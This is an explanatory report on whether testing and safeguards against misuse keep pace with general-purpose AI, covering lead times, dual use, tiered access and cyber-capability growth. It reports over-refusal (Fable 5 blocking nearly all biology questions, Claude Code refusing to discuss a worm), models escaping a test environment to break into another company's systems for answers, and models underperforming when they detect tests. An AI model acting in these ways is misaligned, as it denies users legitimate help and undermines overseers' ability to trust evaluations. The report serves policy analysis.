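# Can evaluation and mitigation of misuse keep pace with the growth of general-purpose AI?

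## What would it mean for testing and safeguards to keep pace?

General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, can do many kinds of task, including writing, coding and answering scientific questions. A narrow system does one thing, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Developers train general-purpose models on enormous quantities of text and other data, and they cannot always predict which abilities will result. Many of those abilities can be used for both good and harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that systems that write working code also help create malware.

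Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm, as when a thief gets a chatbot to write malware. To learn how much a model could help with misuse, developers and government institutes run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it can do, or help with, tasks that could cause severe harm. In cybersecurity, the test may be a capture-the-flag exercise, a puzzle used to train security staff, in which the model has to get past a computer's defences and find a hidden piece of information. If the result is worrying, the developer adds safeguards to make misuse harder, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon.

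Many developers set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists twelve companies that have published one. Bengio and colleagues give a typical commitment: if a model can meaningfully help novices make biological or chemical weapons, the company will tighten its security, control how people can use the model and monitor that use in real time.

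Most of these measures work only while the developer controls access to the model. With an open-weight model, such as R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights"), run them on their own computers and alter them. The developer cannot recall the copies or monitor their use, and a determined user can remove the safeguards.

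### The order of events

Suppose a developer trains a model that turns out to be good at finding flaws in software. The ability forms during pre-training, which takes weeks or months, or during post-training, when developers alternate between refining the model and testing it. Tests may not detect the ability until well after it forms, because extra computing time and software tools may draw out performance that a plain test missed. Once a test detects the ability, the developer builds safeguards and has to test again to see how much risk remains. The developer then releases the model, sometimes to a small group first.

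OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through the later steps in the summer of 2026. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited the model to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time to assess what it could do. OpenAI released it publicly on July 9.

After one company releases a new system, rival developers can often match it within months, according to an article in Lawfare, and downloadable (open-weight) models follow. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in the search for software flaws, estimates these delays. At the level of skill that the survey classes as capable, publicly available systems followed the first system within seven months on every task. Open-weight models took about ten months for finding flaws and confirming them. At expert level, the delays for those two tasks were about nine months and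 about a year. All of these figures are upper bounds, because the survey dates each step by the first documented use on real software, and a model may have had the skill for some time before anyone documented it.

### Two durations

Testing and safeguards keep pace if people can evaluate a dangerous ability, build safeguards and prepare defences outside the model, such as repaired software or stocks of protective equipment, before the ability becomes widely available. The lead time is the interval between the first evidence of the ability and its wide availability. If the work takes ten months and the lead time is eight, society is exposed for two months.

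The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, describes an idea closely related to lead time, the "adaptation buffer": a limited window in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare. Toner expects every such window to close because matching any fixed level of ability gets rapidly cheaper, even as training the best model in the world gets more expensive. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. The fixed level is what matters for misuse, since someone who wants to attack a power grid needs only a model good enough for that. Toner therefore thinks that trying to keep such abilities scarce forever would become steadily more invasive and less effective. Policy can still lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability somewhat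 or by forecasting an ability earlier.

The idea of preparing society is older than the buffer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes changing what AI can do from adapting society to it, and likens this to a distinction in climate policy. Its precedents suggest that adaptation can be slow. Pedestrian road collisions and smoking in the United Kingdom both eventually fell, but this took decades.

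Some of the work can run in parallel. A hospital can improve its network security, and a government can stockpile masks, while a developer is still testing a model or before the model exists. Engineers can build filters and account monitoring for an earlier model and reuse much of that work for a new one. Other steps must happen in order. Nobody can run the final tests on a model that is still in training, or measure how well safeguards hold before they are in place. Outside defences also include steps that must happen in order. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes how, once someone finds a software flaw, developers must write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else, and then the administrators of each affected system must check it again. The paper adds that AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them.

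The time needed is therefore the length of the longest chain, which can be much shorter than the sum of the tasks. In an invented example with a lead time of ten months, evaluation takes one month, building and testing safeguards takes three, and preparing outside defences takes twelve. Done one after another, these tasks take sixteen months. If work on the safeguards and the outside defences starts when the evaluation ends, the total falls to thirteen months, which is still longer than the lead time. But if a good forecast lets the outside work begin six months before the evaluation, that work ends six months after the evaluation starts, four months before the lead time runs out.

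Safeguards and outside defences also have different deadlines. A company's safeguards must work on the day it releases its own model, and the company can postpone that day. The outside defences must be ready when other models without adequate safeguards reach the same ability, and no single company controls that date. (If the safeguards on the released model fail, the release itself ends the lead time.)

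A developer can give defenders private access to a model before its general release. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it gave its Mythos model to a small group of organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic analysis, finds that a temporary lead helps defenders, but that they do not benefit, and may end up worse off, when their AI and attackers' AI improve equally. Ee and Kraprayoon are more worried that defenders may not use that time. Hospitals and water utilities often lack the staff to turn a capable model into better security, and early access does not protect them if they cannot act on it.

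The arithmetic makes both durations look easier to measure than they are. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes among the lag between the release dates of two comparable models, the time that particular people need to find and use a substitute, and the moment when an attack or a defence is in operation. Lags between release dates show when a comparable model became obtainable, and the survey's delays above show when someone first documented using one on real software. Neither shows how long a particular attacker or defender will need.

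There is also the rhythm at which new abilities arrive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes τ_AI for the typical interval between consequential changes in capability reaching deployment, and τ_response for the time needed to assess such a change and respond adequately. When τ_AI < τ_response, the next change arrives before the response to the last one is complete. That sounds like losing, but it does not follow that protection is falling further behind. The changes may be small, the safety margins may be wide, or one improvement in controls may cover several changes at once. For the gap to widen, capability has to grow faster than control:

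dC_AI/dt > dC_control/dt

This definition is harder to apply than to state because no accepted scale measures capability and control in the same units. In practice, people have to ask whether testing and safeguards are keeping pace with each ability separately.

All of this concerns misuse, but a model can also do harm by acting wrongly without anyone intending it to. Bengio and colleagues treat such malfunctions as a separate category of risk, though the same tests and dates matter for both. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts a cyber-capability evaluation in which OpenAI's models got out of their closed test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to obtain the answers. The evaluation was meant to measure a skill that criminals could use, but it also exposed models misbehaving unprompted.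 A company cannot prevent malfunctions by vetting its customers, and a model that misbehaves inside the developer's own network can do damage long before it is widely available. Toner similarly limits the adaptation buffer to misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of powerful tools but none of adapting to machines smarter than themselves.

### Thin evidence or late evidence

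Tests do not give quick, clear answers, which makes the durations much harder to compare. This problem is central to the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report, and more than 100 experts guided it.

The report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. A model may do well on multiple-choice questions by taking shortcuts, or because its training data contained the questions, and then perform poorly in practice. Tests can also miss problems. In one study the report cites, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored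 about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models. A more troubling finding for misuse is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in some experiments have performed below their true ability. A dangerous skill could then go undetected, and nobody would prepare for it in the months before it became widely available.

More testing narrows this gap but doesn't close it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that a model might behave worse than anything testers find.

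This creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The choice is harder because the best systems improve significantly from month to month and major legislation typically takes years. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI described the same problem in July 2026, saying that policymakers need scientific evidence but that it may become clear only after the chance to act has passed. Bengio also co-chairs that panel, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

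Capability thresholds are an attempt to get around the dilemma by having developers decide on a response in advance, so they don't have to start debating it when the evidence arrives. But developers still need a test that shows whether a model has crossed the threshold. In 2025 several developers found that they had no such test for biological weapons. They could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices, so they released the models with additional safeguards as a precaution. They were acting on limited evidence, but adding unnecessary safeguards was probably the less serious mistake to risk, because a company can loosen a filter later.

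Bengio and colleagues judge overall that techniques for managing the risks are "improving but insufficient", while capabilities have advanced faster than many experts anticipated. In his launch statement, included in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, Bengio called the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to implement effective safeguards a critical challenge.

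The 2026 report acknowledges that its contributors disagree about how fast capabilities will improve and whether present safeguards will prove adequate, and that for most of the risks there is only limited systematic data on how often harm occurs and how bad it is. It makes no specific policy recommendations and covers only evidence published before December 2025. Its leaders had already announced the first interim update to the previous edition, in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, because a single annual report could not keep up. According to CSIS, the UK's AI Security Institute was reporting by May 2026 that the length of cyber task a leading model can complete on its own doubles every few months. The 2026 report's account of the dilemma still holds, but its figures for what models can do are now several doublings out of date.

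## Why can the same model help both defenders and attackers?

Knowledge or a tool is dual use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. The term comes from export control, where it covers civilian goods that also have military uses. Since 1996, the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement have kept a shared list of dual-use goods and technologies and agreed to control their export. In the life sciences, dual use usually refers to research that scientists do for good reasons but that someone else could use to cause harm. The best-known dispute began in 2011, after two laboratories made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets to study pandemic risk. A US advisory board asked journals to leave key details out of the papers, then accepted revised versions the next year.

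Export control works best on things that officials can list and count. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, note that much of the regime around the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts chemicals and their precursors, and not information about how toxic they are. Software already strained this approach before chatbots. In 2021 two researchers altered a drug-discovery program so that it favoured toxicity instead of penalising it. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, it listed over 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than known chemical warfare agents. (Making any of them would still have taken ingredients, equipment and skill.)

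Unlike that program, which did one job, a general-purpose model does thousands, so restricting the whole model affects all of them. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, because a jailbreak, an input that gets past a model's safeguards, could have let attackers use them for hacking. Newswav's *Cyber security experts warn White House of 'dangerous' Anthropic ban* reported that the company had to block both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Even customers who had never asked the models about security lost access. HLTH (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored access by early July.

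### Finding a flaw, fixing an experiment

Suppose someone gives a model a program's source code and asks it to find security flaws. The model points to a mistake and explains what could go wrong. The program's maintainer needs that information to write a fix, and an attacker needs it to break into computers that still run the unfixed version. A model that gets better at finding and explaining flaws therefore becomes more useful to both.

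Defenders and attackers still do similar work after they find a flaw. Defenders often build a working attack to confirm that the flaw is real and that the fix stops the attack. Companies also hire penetration testers to try to break into their networks. These people differ from criminals in having permission, and OpenAI accordingly defines "cyber abuse" to include dual-use activity that someone carries out with malicious intent or without proper authorisation. Neither intent nor authorisation is visible in the code. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a user who asks for the most effective ways to hack a network. That user could be a thief or the person whose job is to protect the network.

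Laboratory work has the same problem. A biologist whose cultures keep dying might ask a model what went wrong, and so might someone trying to grow a pathogen for a weapon. Even the name of the organism may not reveal which of them is asking. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. Unlike a software flaw, which loses its value to attackers once everyone has installed the fix, advice on growing a pathogen remains useful to them indefinitely.

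Knowing who is asking helps, but it isn't enough. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used its Claude models for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The scientists had the training that a vetting officer would look for, and the potential use of their research in weapons doesn't show what they intended.

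### What a restriction costs

Since requests look alike, nearly every measure against misuse also blocks some good uses. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use trade-off and propose two ratios for judging it:

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a use)

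Multiplied together, they give the harm that a restriction prevents divided by the value that it destroys. A result above 1 favours the restriction, before counting the cost of running it. (In words, the paper at one point defines the targetedness ratio the other way up, but the formula is the version that fits its argument.)

A filter is harder to justify when misuse is rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them from people planning harm, and its filter catches 90% of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It then blocks 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, or about 111 legitimate requests for every harmful one. If blocking a request removes all of its benefit or harm, the filter is worthwhile only when the average misuse does at least 111 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. Misuse to build a biological weapon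 easily meets that condition, but misuse to write a clumsy phishing email may not.

The formula helps organise the argument but does little to settle it, because nobody knows how many misuses there are. It also leaves out where a blocked attacker goes next. If the attacker can get an answer from another model, the filter prevents much less harm than the number of blocked requests suggests. This is close to Toner's objection to keeping abilities scarce.

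In an open letter about the June order, security researchers and leaders from companies including Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom argued that the ban was itself dangerous because of its effect on defenders. A security team that cannot use a model may leave a flaw open for an attacker to find. Anderljung and Hazell's ratio can account for this, since they count wider benefits as part of a use's value, but the effect on defenders makes the harm done by a cyber restriction much harder to estimate. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on the model's hacking features would prevent some legitimate defensive work, and that the safeguards might stop tasks unrelated to security.

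Anderljung and Hazell concede that restricting an ability is often a blunt measure. Society mostly deals with deliberate harm after the act, when much more is known about what a person did, by limiting the damage and punishing offenders. They would restrict abilities when those later measures are too weak, the harm is severe, or the restriction can be precise.

### Removing the ability or refusing the request

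The most thorough response is to produce a model that lacks the ability, for instance by leaving material out of its training data. No jailbreak can draw out what the model never learned. But vaccine researchers lose the ability along with weapon-makers, and no vetting programme can give it back to them. Removing an ability makes sense when it has hardly any good use, such as generating fake nude images of real people, Anderljung and Hazell's example. It makes much less sense for finding software flaws, which any careful programmer needs to do.

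Developers train the model to refuse some requests, but it keeps the ability to fulfill them. Many also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. As long as these safeguards work, they stop people who ask openly and slow down those who disguise their purpose. The drawback is over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions, accepting that many of them were harmless. Blocked questions went to Opus 5, a less capable model, so users still got an answer. The company reasoned that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. On August 7, 2026, it introduced a retrained classifier that, in its own tests, cut these diversions by about 85%. In the invented service above, an 85% cut in wrongful blocks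 would lower the ratio from 111 to about 17, provided the filter still caught as many misuses. The change mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Fable 5 continued to divert requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists still could not use it for research.

How much a model over-refuses depends heavily on the company that serves it. *RefusalBench* gave 19 leading models the same biology prompts, including borderline and dual-use ones, in May 2026 and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through others, which the study attributes mainly to the route of access rather than the trained models. Three of the most permissive models didn't refuse even the 15 prompts included as ones a model should refuse. A high refusal rate means little by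 itself, because a model can reach it by refusing everyone.

### Scoring both kinds of error

Tests of over-refusal therefore pair harmful prompts with harmless ones. XSTest, an early example, combines harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe. AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists it as saturated, meaning models now score too high for the test to distinguish between them. *FORTRESS* (2025) has 500 adversarial prompts on national security and public safety, each with a harmless counterpart. Scale Labs publishes a risk score and an over-refusal score for each model it tests on FORTRESS.

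The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026, combines the two errors in one score. According to *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index uses four public evaluations, including FORTRESS, and one of the company's own that tests whether models still refuse when common adversarial techniques are used. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. The company tests proprietary models through their developers' services. It runs open-weight models locally without added safety classifiers, as a motivated attacker could.

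The weight given to refusals can change which model ranks first. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while another refuses 80% and answers 95%. The second wins in a simple average, by 87.5 to 77.5, but the first wins by about 86 to 84 if refusals count three times as much. Choosing the weights therefore means judging how many good uses are worth giving up to stop a bad one, a judgement that Anderljung and Hazell wanted decision-makers to make openly.

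Artificial Analysis also limited the first version to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have "no legitimate use". This gives the industry a baseline it can agree on, but the index therefore measures the trade-off where it is mildest. A model could score very well by refusing plainly malicious requests and answering plainly innocent ones, even if it refused to help any virologist. The spread of results in *RefusalBench* is better evidence for dual-use requests, and it suggests that companies have not agreed on how to handle them.

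### Who gets the stronger version?

Tiered access gives stronger abilities, or looser safeguards, only to vetted users. OpenAI's rationale, quoted in TechRound, is that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. A company that knows a request comes from a hospital's security team can answer a question it would refuse from a stranger. The table lists the main cybersecurity tiers, from OpenAI's Daybreak programme and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

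| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check and a description of the work; decision in about two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence such as certifications or past test reports, and staff background checks; target of two weeks |
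| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government; no target time |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking fixes | Individuals and organisations | Review of identity and intended use; individuals also need a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Separate approval with stronger verification |

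Approved users still face limits. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference in every tier, and normally requires users to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards in place when Daybreak Blue users work with its newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Life-science programmes put more emphasis on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution must also have controls against insiders abusing their access, and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. A separate OpenAI programme lets selected institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas while still blocking help with weaponisation. OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*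 that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

These measures stop anonymous attackers and leave records that help in investigating others. They do not stop a trusted employee with bad intentions or a thief who gets into an approved account, which is why the programmes ask for background checks and security keys. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes the vetting as "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Legitimate users have to fill in forms, give up some privacy and wait, and some never apply. One security practitioner, writing for AppSec Santa (2026), was analysing a worm that targeted Anthropic's Claude Code, but Claude Code refused to discuss it and sent him to the verification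 form. A large bank can assign someone to fill that in, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software may give up.

Critics also object that private companies are making these decisions. Gounder stresses that Anthropic blocked the five biology cases voluntarily, without legal guardrails, so another company could have let the work continue. Others worry about the legitimate users a company turns away. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. When it considers an organisation, it weighs the legal environment of the organisation's country and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access. It takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable questions, but they are much like those asked by export-licensing officials, who answer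 to a government. A commenter on Hacker News accused OpenAI of contradicting itself by writing that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" while restricting who can use its strongest cyber abilities.

Letting governments decide who gets access would make the decision more accountable, though not necessarily more precise. The government order in June cut off both defenders and attackers. The US government already helps review each applicant for Anthropic's highest tier, so a defender outside the United States has to satisfy both an American company and the American government.

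## How fast are the relevant capabilities growing?

The best evidence on growth comes from cybersecurity. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, estimated that the length of cyber tasks these models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised that estimate to 4.7 months, and two models that appeared in April exceeded both trends. For biology, AISI has published test scores but no doubling time.

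### How to estimate a time horizon

Ordinary test scores are a poor measure of growth because nobody can say whether a rise from 60% to 80% on one test is bigger than a rise from 20% to 40% on another. A time horizon avoids this problem by using the time a human expert needs for a task as its scale, which has meaning outside the test.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, mostly with the same instructions and tools as the model, and averages the times of those who succeed. (It uses the geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow person.) Where it has no reliable times, it often relies on experts' estimates. The model then attempts each task six times. Next, METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human a given time. One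 way to write such a curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The last step is to choose a reliability, such as 50% or 80%, and read off the task length where the curve crosses it.

Under the formula, a hypothetical model with h = 2 hours and β = 1 has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task, a 50% chance for a two-hour task and a 20% chance for an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes and its 50% horizon is two hours, so comparing one model's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon would be badly misleading. The choice of threshold matters much less for measuring growth. If the curve's steepness stays the same, both horizons double together, and METR finds very similar trends for the two.

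A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people. Models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the task, and someone who already knows the system may need far less time.

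### The cyber estimates

AISI applied this method to a set of self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting security weaknesses. It published its first public estimate in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. At 50% reliability, the horizon had grown from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling at least every eight months.

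The newer estimate comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. It uses 80% reliability and starts in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Under those conditions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. The two estimates cover different periods and models, so the drop from 8 months to 4.7 does not mean that progress nearly doubled in speed over one winter.

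The 4.7-month figure doesn't depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The tasks are a weaker point because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of them, and just six tasks were estimated to take eight hours or more.

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026. Mythos Preview solved all six of those tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. AISI later counted these among the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing. It could not tell whether they were a one-off or the start of a faster trend, partly because its longest task took only 12 hours. Without the token limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

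Other groups have found similar rates. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, describes a June 2025 estimate based on five existing benchmarks, which gave a doubling time of about five months and a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models of the day. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. These studies use METR's method, so they would share any flaw in it.

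METR mostly measures performance on software tasks, a broader skill that overlaps with hacking. From METR's results, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Such estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from about 165 days to about 131.

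METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), describes abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. That weakness is little reason to expect models to be weak at hacking, because a computer can often check immediately whether a break-in has worked.

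### What a delay costs

If ability doubles every d months, a delay of t months multiplies it by:

2^(t/d)

The growth factor over six months is about 1.7 when d is 8 and about 2.4 when d is 4.7. Over a year, the factors are 2.8 and 5.9, respectively. The table applies the formula to the main estimates.

| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, late 2025 | Cyber | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | About 8 months | 1.7 times |
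| Lyptus Research, via The Decoder | Cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 2.1 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 2.4 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | Since 2023 | About 4.3 months | 2.6 times |
| AISI, from METR's results | Software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 2.7 times |

An error in the doubling time, d, matters more the longer the delay. Halving d squares the growth over any period, so growth of 2.4 times in six months would become 5.9 times. Such a halving is plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But that assessment measured general ability, and nobody has shown that cyber skills sped up by the same amount.

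The formula multiplies the horizon and not the danger. A model whose horizon goes from five minutes to ten has doubled its ability without becoming much of a threat. For misuse, the useful calculation is how long models take to reach a particular level L from a present horizon h:

t = d × log₂(L/h)

Eight hours is 30 times Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon, or about 4.9 doublings, which should take 39 months at the slower rate and 23 months at the faster one. Mythos Preview was solving eight-hour tasks about seven months after Sonnet 4.5's release. The comparison is a little unfair, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the most capable model at hacking at the time. But even from a horizon four times as long, the faster trend would have taken about 14 months, so anyone who had planned defences around the published doubling time would have been unprepared.

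### Attacks on whole networks

A real intrusion involves dozens of linked steps, but short exercises test skills one at a time, so AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The first, "The Last Ones", imitates a 32-step attack on a small company and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

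The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the network's ordinary office IT section, so the failure is little evidence of how skilled it is with industrial equipment.

By May, AISI had tested a later version of the same model, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the rise from 3 to 6 between versions is weak evidence of improvement. The first completion of "Cooling Tower" is stronger evidence. A developer can evidently make a model more dangerous without renaming it, and testing only new releases would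 miss the change.

Both ranges had weak defences. AISI then spent five months building "Zero Energy", a range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the range as having stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

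In about four months, OpenAI's models went from never succeeding on this range to succeeding in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, never broke in, though AISI thinks that more time, more tokens or better prompting might have helped it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded on all 12 attempts in November 2026, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

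The models were running without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so a member of the public could not expect the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a set-up error also gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold, though they still had no passwords. The next version of the test will assess breaking in and moving around inside separately. The error weakens the claim that the models can get into such a network from outside, but it does not explain how they found a route through a network where nobody had planted one. AISI says they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

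AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to hold for much longer. By the formula, one reason it didn't is that such a test takes five months to build, and at a doubling time of 4.7 months, horizons roughly double in that time.

### Biology and chemistry

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* also covers laboratory science, for models released up to October 2025. AISI asked models more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In 2022 the best models scored roughly 23% in biology, about 40% below the experts. They overtook the experts in early 2024 and scored roughly 61% in 2025, about 60% above them.

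Models improved at more practical tasks as well. In late 2024 they first wrote step-by-step laboratory protocols that met AISI's standard for feasibility, and AISI confirmed selected protocols in a real laboratory. By late 2025 they were up to 90% better than human experts at advising on experiments that had gone wrong. They were less reliable at long design tasks. For example, they could find genetic sequences in online databases but struggled to design a plasmid (a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering) from beginning to end.

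None of this gives a doubling time that can be compared with the cyber figure. A score of 61% cannot double on a test that stops at 100%, and growth on such a test must slow even if the underlying ability keeps rising. METR has found exponential growth in several other fields, but with very different time horizons, and the examples AISI cites (mathematics, visual computer use and competitive programming) are all done on a computer.

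There is also reason to expect laboratory skills to grow at a different rate. Developers have made much of their recent progress with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Newsroom America notes that this works well for code and mathematics, where software can check a solution automatically, and less well where success is slow to confirm. A cell culture, for example, may take days.

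The two fields are partly connected, though. AISI's *Blog* lists an October 2026 study of whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, faster progress in coding would also give people new abilities in biology, perhaps suddenly. The other biology study listed for that month is about a safeguard. Neither study gives a growth rate, so planners have no measured rate for biology and would be guessing if they used the one for hacking.

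### From scores to danger

The most serious gap in the cyber evidence is that no people were defending the networks. The first two ranges had no defensive tools, and a model was not penalized for setting off an alarm. "Zero Energy" had automated controls but no security team to notice the intruder and respond. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no real users or cloud systems, so a model had fewer ways in but less to search.

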